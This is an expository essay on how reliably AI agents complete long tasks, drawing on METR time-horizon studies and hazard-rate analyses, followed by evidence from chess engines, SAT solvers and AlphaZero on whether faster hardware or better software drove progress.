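The best result matters most when each attempt takes few resources and, as with extra speed, when the attempts differ and somebody can recognise the good ones. Reliability matters most when all the parts have to work together, or when a mistake could go unnoticed for a long time. Most research projects need both at different times. Somebody has to have an unusual idea, then write thousands of lines of code and run the experiment correctly to test it.

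Even a laboratory that cares only about its best ideas needs reliable tests to find them. Suppose a laboratory tests 1,000 ideas, of which 10 are good, with experiments that give the wrong answer 5% of the time. Nearly all the good ideas pass, but so do about 50 of the 990 bad ones, so only 16% of the ideas that pass are good. If the experiments are wrong only 0.5% of the time, this rises to 67%. The ideas are no better, but the laboratory wastes far less time building on bad ones. Consistent work can therefore be valuable in a search for rare successes, even if the consistent worker never has a good idea.

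### Whether current models have these advantages

Language models are designed to give up some of a computer's consistency. At each step a model assigns a probability to every possible next token, and the software usually picks one at random according to these probabilities, so the same question can get a right answer one time and a wrong one the next. Developers can remove most of this variation by having the software always pick the most likely token, but that also removes variation needed to search for new ideas. And if the model misinterprets a question, it will then misinterpret it every time.

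Language models retain some passages from their training word for word, but most of what they retain is approximate. The text a model is working on, its context, contains every word exactly, but the model may not use all of it equally well. In *Lost in the Middle* (2023), Liu, Lin and colleagues found that the models of that time answered questions best when the relevant passage was near the beginning or end of a long input. Later models accept much longer inputs, so they also have more text to overlook.

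A model's parameters normally stay fixed while it works, so whatever it discovers in one session is lost afterward unless the model or its user saves it as text. The saved notes are exact, but they contain only what seemed worth writing down at the time. A human researcher who spends a year on a problem also gets better at it in ways that notes don't record.

Models can make up for much of this by using ordinary programs. A model that makes mistakes in long multiplication can write a few lines of code to get the exact answer, or to search a million log files without skipping any. Yudkowsky speculated that an advanced AI might build such programs into its own thinking, as if the chess champion Garry Kasparov could write search programs that fed his intuition about the board. Current models do a slower version of this, since they have to write out the program and read the result. They still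 have to decide what to calculate, and an exact program doesn't help if they choose wrongly.

In *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns*, Sinha, Arun and colleagues (2025) tested how well models carry out long tasks when planning and knowledge don't limit them. They gave each model a list of words with a number attached to each. In every round, the model received some of the words and had to look up their numbers and add them to a running total. Larger models kept the total correct for many more rounds than smaller ones, even where the smaller ones made no mistakes in the first round and a test of single steps would have shown no difference.

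Sinha and colleagues also found that when they put false answers into the record of earlier rounds, the models, including larger ones, became more likely to make mistakes in the next round. The chance of failure at each step therefore depends on what came before, contrary to the assumption behind the table above. Models that reason at length before they answer did not show the effect. So a model can get worse as a task goes on for reasons other than fatigue, and the right kind of training can remove at least one of them.

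### From half the time to almost always

The best-known evidence on reliability comes from METR's time horizons. *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* describes how METR fits a curve to a model's success rate as tasks get longer. The usual 50% horizon is the task length at which the curve gives the model a 50% chance of success, and METR also reports an 80% horizon. In *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025), METR found that the 80% horizons were four to six times shorter than the 50% horizons. Both were growing at nearly the same rate, doubling every 204 days at 80% and every 207 days at 50%.

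Ord (2025), in *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?*, proposed a simple explanation. Suppose an AI agent, a model that works through a task by itself, has a constant chance of failing in each minute of the task, measured in human working time. Its success rate then falls like the radioactivity of a decaying element, and its 50% horizon is its half-life. An agent with an even chance of completing Monday's work has only a 25% chance of completing both Monday's and Tuesday's. In general, the horizon at success rate $p$ is

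$$T_p = T_{50}\,\frac{\ln p}{\ln 0.5}.$$

The 80% horizon should then be about a third of the 50% horizon, the 90% horizon about a seventh and the 99% horizon about a seventieth. For Claude 3.7 Sonnet, the best model at the time, METR had measured 59 minutes at 50% and 15 minutes at 80%. Ord considered that ratio, a quarter, close enough to a third given how noisy the data were. He also calculated that if horizons double every seven months, agents that complete tasks of a given length with 50% reliability will reach 80% after about one year, 90% after about two and 99% after about four. Faster doubling would shorten these delays in proportion.

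Human performance didn't fit a constant failure rate. In METR's data, people succeeded about half the time at tasks of an hour and a half, and still more than 20% of the time at twelve hours. With a constant failure rate, they would have succeeded only 0.4% of the time at twelve hours. Ord's paper gives this figure as 6.25%, but that is the value for six hours. Ord suggested that people might be better at recovering from earlier mistakes. He also suggested that the data might mix people of different ability, with the more able ones accounting for most of the successes at long tasks.

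In February 2026 Ord changed his mind about AI agents too. Ord, in *Hazard Rates for AI Agents Decline as a Task Goes On*, credits a new analysis by Gus Hamilton, who fitted a more flexible curve to METR's data:

$$S(t) = e^{-(t/\lambda)^k}.$$

Here $S(t)$ is the success rate on tasks of length $t$, and $\lambda$ sets the overall scale. The failure rate is constant if $k$ is 1, falls as the task goes on if $k$ is below 1, and rises if $k$ is above 1. Hamilton estimated $k$ to be below 1 for every model, mostly around 0.6, and about 0.37 for humans. Newer models had lower failure rates throughout the task, but $k$ had hardly changed. Curves with different values of $k$ can have the same 50% horizon but differ widely at other task lengths.

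| Curve | 80% horizon, as a share of the 50% horizon | 99% horizon, as a share of the 50% horizon | Success on a task eight times the 50% horizon |
|---|---|---|---|
| Constant failure rate ($k = 1$) | 1/3 | 1/69 | 0.4% |
| Typical AI agent ($k = 0.6$) | 1/7 | 1/1,160 | 9% |
| Humans ($k = 0.37$) | 1/21 | 1/93,000 | 22% |

With $k$ at 0.6, Ord's four-year delay before 99% reliability becomes about six years. But the last row shows why it is risky to extend the curve far beyond the data. If people's 50% horizon is an hour and a half, the curve implies that they reach 99% reliability only on tasks that take less than a tenth of a second. METR's log-logistic curve fits about as well as Hamilton's, and Ord notes that it gives 99% horizons about twenty times as long. He regards reliability at this level, which much useful work requires, as deeply uncertain. More data from the same test won't easily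 settle the question, because even if an agent never fails, it takes about 3,000 runs to show with 95% confidence that it fails less than once in a thousand.

Hamilton's curve doesn't establish that agents become more reliable as they work, because a mixture of easy and hard tasks can produce the same pattern. Suppose an agent has a half-life of ten minutes on half the tasks of any given length and ten hours on the other half. It would succeed on 47% of one-hour tasks and 44% of two-hour tasks. If its overall failure rate were constant, its success rate would instead fall to 22% at two hours. The failure rate appears to drop sharply after the first hour, even though it is constant for each kind of task, because almost all the successes by the second hour come from the easy kind. Ord had raised this possibility in a 2025 footnote.

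Zhao (2026), in *Within-task hazards of AI agents*, proves that no curve of success against task length, however well measured, can rule out a failure rate that rises during the task, but shows that repeated runs of the same task can help. If the failure rate is constant, two successes at a one-hour task are as likely as one success at an equally hard two-hour task. In the example above, the chance of succeeding twice at a one-hour task is indeed 44%. If the failure rate falls during a task, the second hour of a long task is safer than a fresh start, so two successes should be less common than one success at double the length. If the rate rises, they should be more common.

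METR had run its tasks several times, so Zhao could apply the test. He found no model for which double successes were clearly rarer, as a falling failure rate would require. For the five strongest models in METR's original data they were more common, which points to a rising rate. METR's newer data are less clear. Three of the five strong models that allow the strictest comparison show the same pattern, but none of the ten strongest does when the analysis uses only tasks that METR timed with human testers. The result also depends on several assumptions that can't be confirmed from the data, including that a long task behaves like a short one that continues. If long tasks are also harder for an AI than their human working time suggests, they would produce the same result. Zhao's paper is a single-author preprint. He states that AI assistants did much of the mathematics and wrote the code,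 and that he checked the proofs and results himself. The proof that the question can't be settled from the curve alone rests on long-established results in statistics and is more secure than the estimates.

Repeated runs also show how much an agent's failures depend on luck. Zhao cites Nguyen and Fithian (2026), who found in *On the Estimation and Validity of AI Time Horizons* that all of a model's runs at a task had the same outcome in 83% of cases, compared with the roughly 60% they would have expected if the runs were independent. In *The Reliability Gap*, Merlet Echavarría (2026) calculated the task length at which a model has an even chance of succeeding in all four of four runs. It was about 2.3 to 2.4 times shorter than the length at which the model has an even chance of succeeding in a single run. If failures were independent and occurred at a constant rate, it would have been four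 times shorter.

By this measure, current agents are already fairly consistent, in failure as well as success. A model that can't do a task will often fail at it again, so running it ten times gives a laboratory much less than ten independent attempts, and a vote among its copies may be unanimous and wrong. Better error checking can recover successes lost to bad luck, but tasks that the model fails every time require a different model, a different approach or a person. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* offers some reason to expect progress here. When METR compared 31 failed runs by a 2023 version of GPT-4 with 32 by a later model, the later one was much more likely to change its approach after a mistake instead of repeating an action that hadn't worked. Both still struggled when a task gave no clear feedback or required them to find relevant information themselves.

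## Did chess programs gain more from faster computers or from better programming?

Chess is one of the few fields in which researchers can measure the effect of computer speed alone. A chess program follows the same rules on a fast computer as on a slow one but looks further ahead, so researchers can change the speed and keep everything else fixed. They can also compare programs written years apart by running them on the same machine. These experiments suggest that faster computers and better programming have both contributed a great deal, with programming contributing somewhat more in recent years. But much of the gain seems to have required both together.

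### How speed buys depth

A classical chess program works by tree search. It generates every legal move in the current position, then every legal reply to each move, and so on for some number of levels, where a level is one move by one side. It then scores the positions at the end. Regan's *Rating Computer Science Via Chess* gives typical values of a little over three pawns for a knight or bishop, about five for a rook and about nine for a queen, with adjustments for such things as an exposed king. Finally, the program works backward through the tree, assuming each side always picks its best move, and plays the move with the best result.

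The tree grows exponentially. If every position has $b$ moves, a search of $d$ levels ends in $b^d$ positions, so a computer with time to score $N$ positions reaches a depth of

$$d = \frac{\ln N}{\ln b}.$$

Chess positions typically have 30 to 40 legal moves. If $b$ is 35, a program that examines a million positions can search just under four levels deep, and each further level takes 35 times as long as the one before.

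Programmers have found ways to reduce the effective value of $b$. The oldest, alpha-beta pruning, skips work that can't affect the choice of move. Once the program has found a good move, it can reject another as soon as it finds a reply that makes that move worse than the first, without looking at the remaining replies. At best this reduces the effective value of $b$ to about its square root, or roughly 6. Later programs also use riskier shortcuts. They search the most promising moves to full depth and the rest less deeply, and they stop early if one side would still be winning after skipping a turn. According to Regan, such shortcuts bring the effective branching factor below 2.

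| Search method | Effective branching factor | Levels reached with a million positions | Extra levels on a computer 1,000 times faster |
|---|---|---|---|
| Every move | 35 | 3.9 | 1.9 |
| Alpha-beta pruning at its best | 6 | 7.7 | 3.9 |
| Alpha-beta plus risky shortcuts | 2 | 20 | 10 |

The same hardware improvement adds about five times as many levels to a modern program's search as to that of a program that examines every move. The levels aren't quite equivalent, because a program that takes shortcuts may miss a forced win ten levels away until its nominal depth reaches twenty. But the shortcuts work very well in practice, and they make faster hardware more valuable.

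### What one more level is worth

In the late 1970s Ken Thompson tested how much search depth affects a chess program's strength. He and Joe Condon had built Belle, a chess machine that relied on pure calculation. The Chessprogramming wiki reports that special-purpose hardware raised its speed from 200 positions a second to about 160,000. Thompson had Belle play copies of itself that differed only in searching one level deeper. Grace (2013) reports in *Algorithmic Progress in Six Domains* that each extra level added around 200 Elo points between ratings of 1,400 and 2,000. The gains became smaller beyond seven levels.

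Grace also cites an estimate that programs of the period needed six times the speed for each extra level. Together the two figures imply about 77 points per doubling of speed. Belle's 800-fold speedup would have added 3.7 levels, or about 750 points if the rate had held throughout.

Thompson's first experiment used only twenty games per match, too few to tell whether the returns to search depth were constant or slowly falling. A player with a 200-point advantage should score 76%, but over twenty games without draws the standard error is almost ten percentage points. A result two standard errors too low would look like a 50-point advantage, and one two standard errors too high would look like a 500-point advantage.

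Experts drew opposite conclusions from such experiments. According to Regan, Hans Berliner and his colleagues, who had built the chess machine HiTech, argued in 1990 that deeper search without more chess knowledge would not produce a world champion in the foreseeable future. The team behind a rival machine, Deep Thought, projected that searching 14 or 15 levels deep, with extensions, would reach a rating of 3400. Deep Thought's successor, Deep Blue, beat the world champion, Garry Kasparov, in 1997, but Regan places its strength between the two projections.

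Each extra level of search helps a chess program less as the search gets deeper, but this was not yet clear in 1997. In *Diminishing Returns for Additional Search in Chess* (1997), Junghanns, Schaeffer and colleagues noted that in several experiments a program searching one level deeper than its opponent scored roughly 80% of the points, a lead of about 240 Elo, and that this appeared to hold as depth increased. In Othello and checkers, extra levels helped less and less. Ernst Heinz found diminishing returns in chess too, in a much larger experiment. He had the commercial program Fritz 6 play 17,150 games against itself at depths of 5 to 12 levels, with more than a thousand games in every match. Heinz reported that as the search got deeper, the program with the extra level won fewer games and drew more, while its share of losses stayed about the same.

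### Halving the compute

*A closer look at chess scalings (into the past)* (Hippke, 2021) measured the returns to speed over a much wider range. Hippke used Stockfish 8, a free program released in 2016 that was then among the strongest. It was rated 3302 on a public list with an average of 22.5 seconds per move on an old processor, enough to examine about 17.5 million positions. Hippke matched the program against a copy with half the time, then matched that copy against another with half of its time, and so on through twelve halvings.

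| Positions per move | Elo rating | Loss from the last halving |
|---|---|---|
| 17,476,000 | 3302 | |
| 8,738,000 | 3288 | 14 |
| 4,369,000 | 3268 | 20 |
| 2,185,000 | 3240 | 28 |
| 1,092,000 | 3205 | 35 |
| 546,000 | 3097 | 108 |
| 273,000 | 3030 | 67 |
| 137,000 | 2977 | 53 |
| 68,000 | 2802 | 175 |
| 34,000 | 2716 | 86 |
| 17,000 | 2439 | 277 |
| 8,500 | 2238 | 201 |
| 4,300 | 1903 | 335 |

The first four halvings lowered the rating by 97 points in total, while the last three lowered it by 813. So a copy with sixteen times its opponent's compute would score about 64% at the fast end, while a copy with only eight times its opponent's compute would score 99% at the slow end.

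The loss measured at each step is unreliable, but the overall pattern is too strong for noise to explain. Hippke played about 100 games per match at the fast end. With no draws, the standard error of each match would be 35 points, as large as the largest of the first four losses. Draws reduce the error, and Hippke increased the number of games to 1,000 in the second half of the table, but the losses there still vary irregularly from step to step.

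Each halving removes about the same number of levels from the search, so the returns to speed fall because each extra level helps less than the one before. This is partly because strong programs draw a lot. Most experts believe that chess is a draw with perfect play, and Regan uses this to argue that ratings have a ceiling. If a program can draw half its games against any opponent, even a perfect one, it scores at least 25%, so no opponent can have a rating more than 191 points above its own. A program near the ceiling may still be finding better moves, but they don't win it many more games.

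Draws can't be the whole explanation, because Grace reports a similar pattern in Go, where draws are rare. Doubling a Go program's compute added roughly 100 points, with the gain shrinking over repeated doublings. The curve also depends on the program. When Hippke added data for another chess program, Houdini 3, its gain per doubling didn't fall below 70 points until it searched more than four million positions per move, compared with about one million for Stockfish 8. He suspected that developers tune their programs for the speeds used in testing and competitions, and that nobody tunes them for very slow machines. If so, some of the steep loss at the bottom of the table comes from that lack of tuning.

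Hippke also estimated when Stockfish 8 could first have beaten the human champion. It would have played at Kasparov's level on an ordinary 1997 home computer, he concluded, whereas the programs then available for home computers did not reach that level until about 2006. His earlier *Measuring hardware overhang* (2020) had put the date at 1994 and estimated that better software was equivalent to 100 to 1,000 times more compute. The dates are rough, since by his 2021 figures a 75-megahertz Pentium from 1995 could examine about 140,000 positions in 22.5 seconds, which corresponds to almost 3,000 points in the table. The comparison with Kasparov is even rougher because, as Regan notes, games between computers don't connect to the human rating system. But the gap is about a decade, so even fairly large errors would not eliminate it.

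### An old program on a new computer

The reverse test is to run an old program on modern hardware. In *Benchmarking an old chess engine on new hardware*, Hippke (2021) first played Rebel 6, a strong program of the 1990s, against a then-current version of Stockfish. Rebel lost all 1,000 games. Hippke calculated from the two programs' published ratings that Rebel would draw about one game in 2,199, so measuring the gap would have taken far more computing time than he had.

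He instead compared Stockfish 3, from 2013, with Stockfish 13, from 2021. The older version needed about 32 times the compute to play as well as the newer one. Over the same eight years, good home computers became about eight times faster at running Stockfish. Giving the older version eight times the compute raised its rating by 189 points.

The share of Stockfish's progress explained by compute depends on how that progress is measured. Versions 3 and 13 are 631 points apart when the Stockfish developers play versions against one another, but only 379 points apart on a rating list that includes many other programs. Testing a program against other versions of itself exaggerates its progress, perhaps because the versions play so similarly that any remaining difference shows up in game after game. The 189 points from compute are 30% of the larger gap and 50% of the smaller one, and Hippke concluded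 that compute explains 30–50% of progress in computer chess and better algorithms the other 50–70%.

This probably gives hardware too much credit. Both gaps are between the two versions running on equal computers, so they exclude the gain from faster ones. The total improvement from 2013 to 2021 would be 189 points from hardware plus 379 or 631 from software, which makes hardware's share a third or a little under a quarter. Counting doublings of compute instead of rating points gives a similar answer. The eightfold gain from hardware is three doublings, and better software was worth 32 times the compute, or five more, so hardware supplied three of the eight doublings.

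The 631-point figure is also hard to reconcile with diminishing returns. The first three doublings gained the old version an average of 63 points each. If five doublings closed the whole gap, the last two would have had to average 221 points each. Even with the smaller gap, they would have had to average 95.

Hippke's games lasted 30 seconds or less. He expected similar results in longer games but hadn't tested them. He left out opening books and tables of solved endgames, which he judged to have little influence. His result covers only one program over eight years, during which the speed of home computers doubled only three times, a slower pace than in earlier decades. An older match supports the same conclusion. Regan cites a 2014 experiment in which a current program on a smartphone soundly beat a ten-year-old program running on hardware 50 times faster.

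### Programs written for their computers

Dividing the gains between hardware and software by percentage assumes that better software helps equally on every computer. Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher, doubted this in *How much chess engine progress is about adapting to bigger computers?* (2021). He distinguished software that is better on any machine from software that is better only because it suits larger machines, and offered a prize for experiments to test the assumption. He wanted to know how quickly software improves when people put more work into it, as a guide to what AI systems might do for AI research.

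To separate the effects of hardware and programming, he proposed two matches. The first would measure how little compute a new program needs to beat an old one running on its original hardware. The second would measure how much compute the old program needs to match the new one running on modern hardware. If the new program could win with a hundredth of the old program's compute, but the old program needed ten thousand times the new program's compute to match it, much of the apparent progress would be adaptation to faster machines.

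Suppose, for example, that a new program spends five times as long on each position as the old one but has an effective branching factor of 3 instead of 6. In a two-level search, the old program examines 36 positions. The new one examines only 9, but they take as long as 45 would take the old program, so it is slower. In a ten-level search, it is about 200 times faster. The new program would therefore be a large improvement, but only on a computer fast enough to search deeply.

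Chess programmers have had to wait for hardware in this way. Modern programs store the location of each kind of piece as a 64-digit binary number, with one digit for each square. Regan writes that people had discussed the method since the late 1950s, but it became clearly superior only when processors could handle all 64 digits in a single step. One could credit that gain to either the hardware or the programming.

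Faster computers also help people write better programs. The Stockfish developers test each change by playing thousands of very quick games, and they could test fewer ideas on slower computers. Since version 12, released in 2020, Stockfish has also used a neural network to score positions, and training the network takes compute. Hippke counted all this as software when comparing versions 3 and 13. Christiano wanted to exclude knowledge gained through computation, or at least measure its influence, because it would make the returns to human programming look larger than they are.

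Historical ratings don't settle the question either. Grace found that all the progress between 2007 and 2012 on the Swedish Chess Computer Association's rating list, one of the longest-running, came in a single jump around the end of 2008. At that time, the association moved to computers with twice the processor speed and four times as many cores, and a much stronger version of the program Rybka took the lead. Grace could tell that both had contributed only by comparing lists that had not changed computers.

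### Beyond chess

Grace's report compares chess with other problems that people have worked on for decades. Overall, she estimated that better algorithms had contributed 50–100% as much as better hardware.

| Problem | Progress, as of 2013 | Contribution of hardware |
|---|---|---|
| Chess | About 50 Elo points a year for four decades | About half, from very noisy data |
| Go | About one handicap stone a year for three decades | About half |
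| Physics simulations | Exponential growth in effective speed | About half |
| Logic puzzles (SAT) | 5–15% a year in recent competitions | Small, since the competition computers changed little |
| Mixed integer programming, used in planning and logistics | Speed roughly doubled every year | None, since the tests used fixed hardware |
| Factoring large numbers | Record grew by 5.5 digits a year for two decades | Unclear, though the compute used rose 10,000-fold |
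| Machine learning | Steeply falling gains in percentage accuracy | Not estimated |

Grace warned that some of these examples had attracted attention because progress was fast. The physics figures, for instance, come from a report that argued for funding large simulations. Competitions are better evidence, because the organisers choose the problems before anyone knows how well the programs will do. Even in competitions, qualities that are easy to measure may improve faster than others that matter as much.

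The data on logic puzzles fit Christiano's suspicion. In these puzzles, known as Boolean satisfiability (SAT) problems, a program has to decide whether any assignment of true and false to a formula's variables makes the formula true. Among puzzles that people had designed or taken from industry, those that at first took less than a second to solve became 9% quicker each year, while those that took more than 100 seconds became 24% quicker. Better algorithms helped most on the large problems that only fast computers could attempt.

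No one has yet done a full experiment testing old and new chess programs on both old and new computers, but Fichte, Hecher and Szeider (2020) did one for SAT solvers in *A Time Leap Challenge for SAT-Solving*. They ran three programs from 1996 to 2003 and three from 2016 to 2019 on both a 1999 home computer and a 2019 server. Each program had 15 minutes for each of 200 problems.

| | 1999 computer | 2019 computer |
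|---|---|---|
| Old programs | 37–73 solved, average 53 | 71–93 solved, average 80 |
| New programs | 77–106 solved, average 94 | 188–195 solved, average 191 |

New programs on the old computer did slightly better than old programs on the new one, and Fichte and colleagues concluded that algorithms had mattered at least as much as hardware. In the table, a new computer alone adds 27 solved problems to the average and new programs alone add 41, but together they add 138, so about half of the gain appears only when both change. The computer accounts for 20% of the gain if it is upgraded first, and 70% if the programs are upgraded first.

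Some of this comes from the scale. Fichte and colleagues chose problems that were neither trivial for new programs nor hopeless for old ones, and with other problems the counts would have combined differently. But the results for individual programs also suggest that programs were adapted to the computers of their time. Grasp, from 1996, solved 73 problems on the old computer and only 76 on the new one, despite twenty years of hardware improvements. MapleSAT, which had won a 2019 competition, was the best of the six programs on the new computer but the worst of the three new programs on the old one. Fichte and colleagues had no firm explanation but suspected, among other things, that its developers had tuned it closely to modern machines.

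For recursive self-improvement, the most relevant case is a laboratory whose digital researchers improve software while using a fixed stock of chips. On the 1999 computer, new programs solved 41 more problems than old ones. That probably understates what such a laboratory would gain, because nobody had spent the intervening twenty years writing programs for that computer. The gain of 111 problems on the 2019 computer is probably too high an estimate, since the people who wrote the old programs had never seen such a machine.

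## Which abilities made chess programs superhuman, and did any program improve itself?

Faster computers and better programming both raised the ratings of chess programs, but ratings don't show which abilities let the programs beat people. A program might win because it is accurate enough never to overlook a capture, because its memory holds more chess than anyone could learn, or because it judges positions better. Researchers have measured how much memory and judgement help a program, and judgement helps far more. The effect of accuracy is harder to isolate.

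### Avoiding blunders

People make mistakes even in positions that computers have solved completely. Programmers work backward from checkmate to build endgame tables, which list the result of perfect play for every position with up to a certain number of pieces. *Assessing Human Error Against a Benchmark of Perfection* (Anderson, Kleinberg and Mullainathan, 2016) compared human moves with a six-piece table. It counted a move as a blunder if it turned a win into a draw or a loss, or a draw into a loss. The data contained 24.6 million positions from online amateur games, many with only three minutes per player, and 880,000 from international tournaments.

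They measured the danger of a position by the share of its legal moves that are blunders, $\beta$. If a player is $c$ times as likely to choose any given sound move as any given blunder, the chance of a blunder is

$$\frac{\beta}{c-(c-1)\beta}.$$

This formula fitted the data well, with $c$ at about 15 for the amateurs and 100 for the tournament players. It implies the following rates.

| Share of legal moves that are blunders | Random player | Amateurs | Tournament players |
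|---|---|---|---|
| 30% | 30% | 2.8% | 0.4% |
| 60% | 60% | 9.1% | 1.5% |
| 90% | 90% | 38% | 8.3% |

Part of the difference between the two groups probably comes from the clock, since tournament players usually have far longer to think. But the danger of the position affected the blunder rate more than the player's skill did. Players rated 2700, among the best in the world, blundered more often in the most dangerous positions than players rated 1200 did in fairly safe ones. In three-minute games, the blunder rate rose sharply in the last ten seconds but hardly depended on the time left before then.

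A program with the table makes no such mistakes. The advantage adds up over a game, because a player who blunders on 1.5% of moves has a 26% chance of at least one blunder in twenty moves. But consistency alone doesn't make a program strong, because a consistent program can still lose to something just beyond its search depth. The copies of the 1970s machine Belle that differed only in search depth were equally consistent, yet their ratings ranged from 1,400 to 2,000.

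### What memory is worth

Perfect recall seems to give chess programs only a small advantage. Hippke estimated in *Benchmarking an old chess engine on new hardware* that endgame tables for seven pieces, which take up 140 terabytes, add about 50 Elo points to a program's rating. He thought that opening books, which store good first moves, had little influence, and that extra working memory added only a few points.

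The Stockfish project's measurements, collected in *Useful data*, show even smaller gains from six-piece tables. The tables added about 15 points to versions 6 to 11. The gain fell to 7 points with the neural network of version 12, and to under 3 in version 15. In Uski's *Brand-new Stockfish tablebase test*, version 17.1 scored only 1.3 points better with the tables than without them over 50,000 games, which is within the margin of error. A program that judges and searches well enough can work out during the game nearly everything it would have looked up in the tables.

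Extra working memory helps a chess program little once it has enough for the positions it meets. Stockfish stores positions it has already examined so that it needn't examine them again when it reaches them by another route. *Useful data* reports that reducing this store from 256 to 128 megabytes had no measurable effect, but reducing it to one megabyte lowered Stockfish's rating by 95 points.

These results may understate the value of exact memory in research. A chess program that loses a stored position can recalculate it from the rules, but a researcher who loses an experimental result has to run the experiment again.

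### Fewer positions, better judgement

The strongest evidence that judgement matters comes from AlphaZero, a program from the AI company DeepMind that learned chess by playing against itself. Its neural network takes a position and produces a probability for each legal move, showing how promising the move looks, and a forecast of the game's result. The search follows one sequence of moves at a time, preferring moves to which the network gives a high probability, that have led to good forecasts, and that it hasn't tried often. It therefore spends most of its effort on a few plausible moves.

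*Mastering Chess and Shogi by Self-Play with a General Reinforcement Learning Algorithm* (Silver, Hubert and colleagues, 2017) reported that in the first match, AlphaZero examined 80,000 positions a second and Stockfish examined 70 million. AlphaZero won 28 games, drew 72 and lost none.

Critics disputed the match conditions. Pineta's *Reaction from Stockfish Author (statement)* reproduces a comment by Tord Romstad, one of Stockfish's original authors. He said the developers had put a lot of effort into the code that decides when to spend more time on a move, and that a fixed minute per move made this code useless. He also objected that the version was a year old and ran with far more parallel search threads than anyone had properly tested. According to chess24, other critics complained that Stockfish had too little working memory.

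DeepMind responded with a larger match in 2018, which Silver, Hubert and colleagues reported in *A general reinforcement learning algorithm that masters chess, shogi, and Go*. Stockfish ran on the same hardware as in a major computer championship, and both programs managed their own time.

| | First match (2017) | Second match (2018) |
|---|---|---|
| Time | One minute per move | Three hours per player, plus 15 seconds per move |
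| Positions per second, AlphaZero | 80,000 | 60,000 |
| Positions per second, Stockfish | 70 million | 60 million |
| AlphaZero's wins, draws and losses | 28, 72, 0 | 155, 839, 6 |
| AlphaZero's score | 64% | 57% |
| Lead implied by the score | 100 Elo | 52 Elo |

The lead fell by about half, more than chance would easily explain, so the critics were probably right that the first match had made AlphaZero's advantage look larger than it was. But AlphaZero still won clearly, and it also won extra matches against a newer development version of Stockfish and a version with a strong opening book. It scored higher than Stockfish even with a tenth of the thinking time, which let it examine only about one ten-thousandth as many positions.

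AlphaZero examined fewer positions than Stockfish, but it didn't necessarily use less compute. It ran a large neural network on every position, using four chips built for that purpose, while Stockfish applied a much simpler formula on ordinary processors and couldn't have used AlphaZero's chips. The match therefore shows that judging positions well can replace an enormous amount of searching, but it doesn't establish that AlphaZero got more strength from the same amount of calculation.

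Stockfish's developers later combined the two approaches. In a tournament among versions 7 to 15 in *Useful data*, version 12, which introduced a neural network, gained 174 points over version 11, nearly twice the gain of any other release. The network had to be fast as well as accurate, so it updates its previous calculation after each move instead of starting again. When the developers switched this off in a 2023 version, the program lost 46% of its speed and about 68 points. Version 16.1 dropped the handwritten scoring rules completely.

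By April 2026, Stockfish was rated 3652 on one widely used list and Leela Chess Zero, a free program modelled on AlphaZero, was rated 3444, according to *How Reasoning Evolves from Post-Training Data* (2026). Stockfish, the most successful program, examines many positions and judges each with a small network.

### Playing without search

Removing search from a chess program shows how well it can play on judgement alone. In *Amortized Planning with Large-Scale Transformers*, Ruoss, Delétang and colleagues (2024) used Stockfish 16 to estimate the chance of winning after each legal move in positions from ten million human games, then trained a network to predict these estimates. The network plays the legal move it rates highest, without searching through the opponent's possible replies.

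The largest version, with 270 million parameters, reached 2895 in fast games against people on the website Lichess, a rating that Ruoss and colleagues describe as grandmaster level. Against other programs on the same site, it reached 2299. Ratings from separate groups of opponents aren't directly comparable, and people with only seconds to think may miss errors that a program would exploit. A tournament between programs gives a more consistent comparison.

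| Program | Rating without search | Rating with search |
|---|---|---|
| AlphaZero, choosing by move probabilities | 1777 | 2470 |
| AlphaZero, choosing by forecast result | 1992 | 2470 |
| Leela Chess Zero, choosing by move probabilities | 2292 | 2858 |
| Leela Chess Zero, choosing by forecast result | 2418 | 2858 |
| DeepMind's 270-million-parameter network | 2299 | |
| Stockfish 16, 50 milliseconds for each legal move | | 2711 |

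Searching only 400 simulated lines per move raised the ratings of AlphaZero and Leela by 440 to almost 700 points. Judgement alone produces strong play, but even a little search adds a great deal. *Tracing the Thought of a Grandmaster-level Chess-Playing Transformer* (2026) studied a newer Leela network that chose each move in a single pass and beat a human player rated above 2100 in all five games.

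Memorised positions can't explain such results. Only 1.3% of the puzzle positions that Ruoss and colleagues used as a test had appeared in training, and the largest network solved 95% of the puzzles. But much of what looks like judgement in these programs is the result of earlier search. The network's training data represented 8,864 days of Stockfish's calculation on a single processor, about 24 years. The network condensed that work into a form that runs quickly, but it lost some strength and finished about 400 points below Stockfish.

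### Forty-nine years or four hours

Chess programs took almost half a century to go from beginner to superhuman level, according to AI Impacts' *Time for AI to cross the human performance range in chess* (2020). It counts from 1957, when a program apparently played at a rating of about 800, the level of a human beginner, to 2006, when Rybka 1.2 reached 2902 on the Swedish Chess Computer Association's list and Kasparov, the highest-rated person, had 2851. The 1957 rating is poorly supported because it comes from a diagram that Moravec published without giving a source. Ending the count at Deep Blue's match victory in 1997 would give 40 years, though winning a match doesn't prove that the machine had a higher rating.

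These figures imply an average gain of 43 points a year up to 2006. The best program on the Swedish list was rated 3558 in July 2020, so the average gain after 2006 was about 47 points a year. This small difference means little, because the list's computers also got faster and the early figure is uncertain. In *Historic trends in chess AI*, AI Impacts found no jump worth more than ten years of ordinary progress between 1984 and 2018. Progress did not visibly accelerate when programs overtook people, which is consistent with people still writing the improvements.

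AlphaZero overtook Stockfish four hours into its nine hours of training. In those nine hours it played about 44 million games, or 1,360 a second. A person playing ten games a day would need 12,000 years to play as many. Training was this fast partly because 5,000 specialised chips generated the games. A single chip would have needed 20,000 hours, or more than two years, to overtake Stockfish.

The 49 years include the time spent inventing search methods, scoring rules and faster computers, but AlphaZero's four hours began after DeepMind's researchers had designed the network, the search and the training procedure and had tried an earlier version on Go. A laboratory starting without that work would have needed years of research plus four hours to produce a superhuman program.

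### What self-play improves

AlphaZero began with random parameters and no knowledge of chess except the rules. It then improved through a feedback loop. The search chooses better moves than the network would by itself, so training adjusts the network to anticipate what the search will choose. The next search starts from a better network and finds better moves again. Leaving out a small term that keeps the parameters from growing too large, the training reduces

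$$(z-v)^2 - \sum_a \pi_a \log p_a.$$

Here $v$ is the network's forecast of the game's result, and $z$ is the result itself: 1 for a win, 0 for a draw and −1 for a loss. The network gives each move $a$ a probability $p_a$, and the search gives it a probability $\pi_a$. Minimizing the first term makes the forecast more accurate, and minimizing the second brings the network's probabilities closer to the search's.

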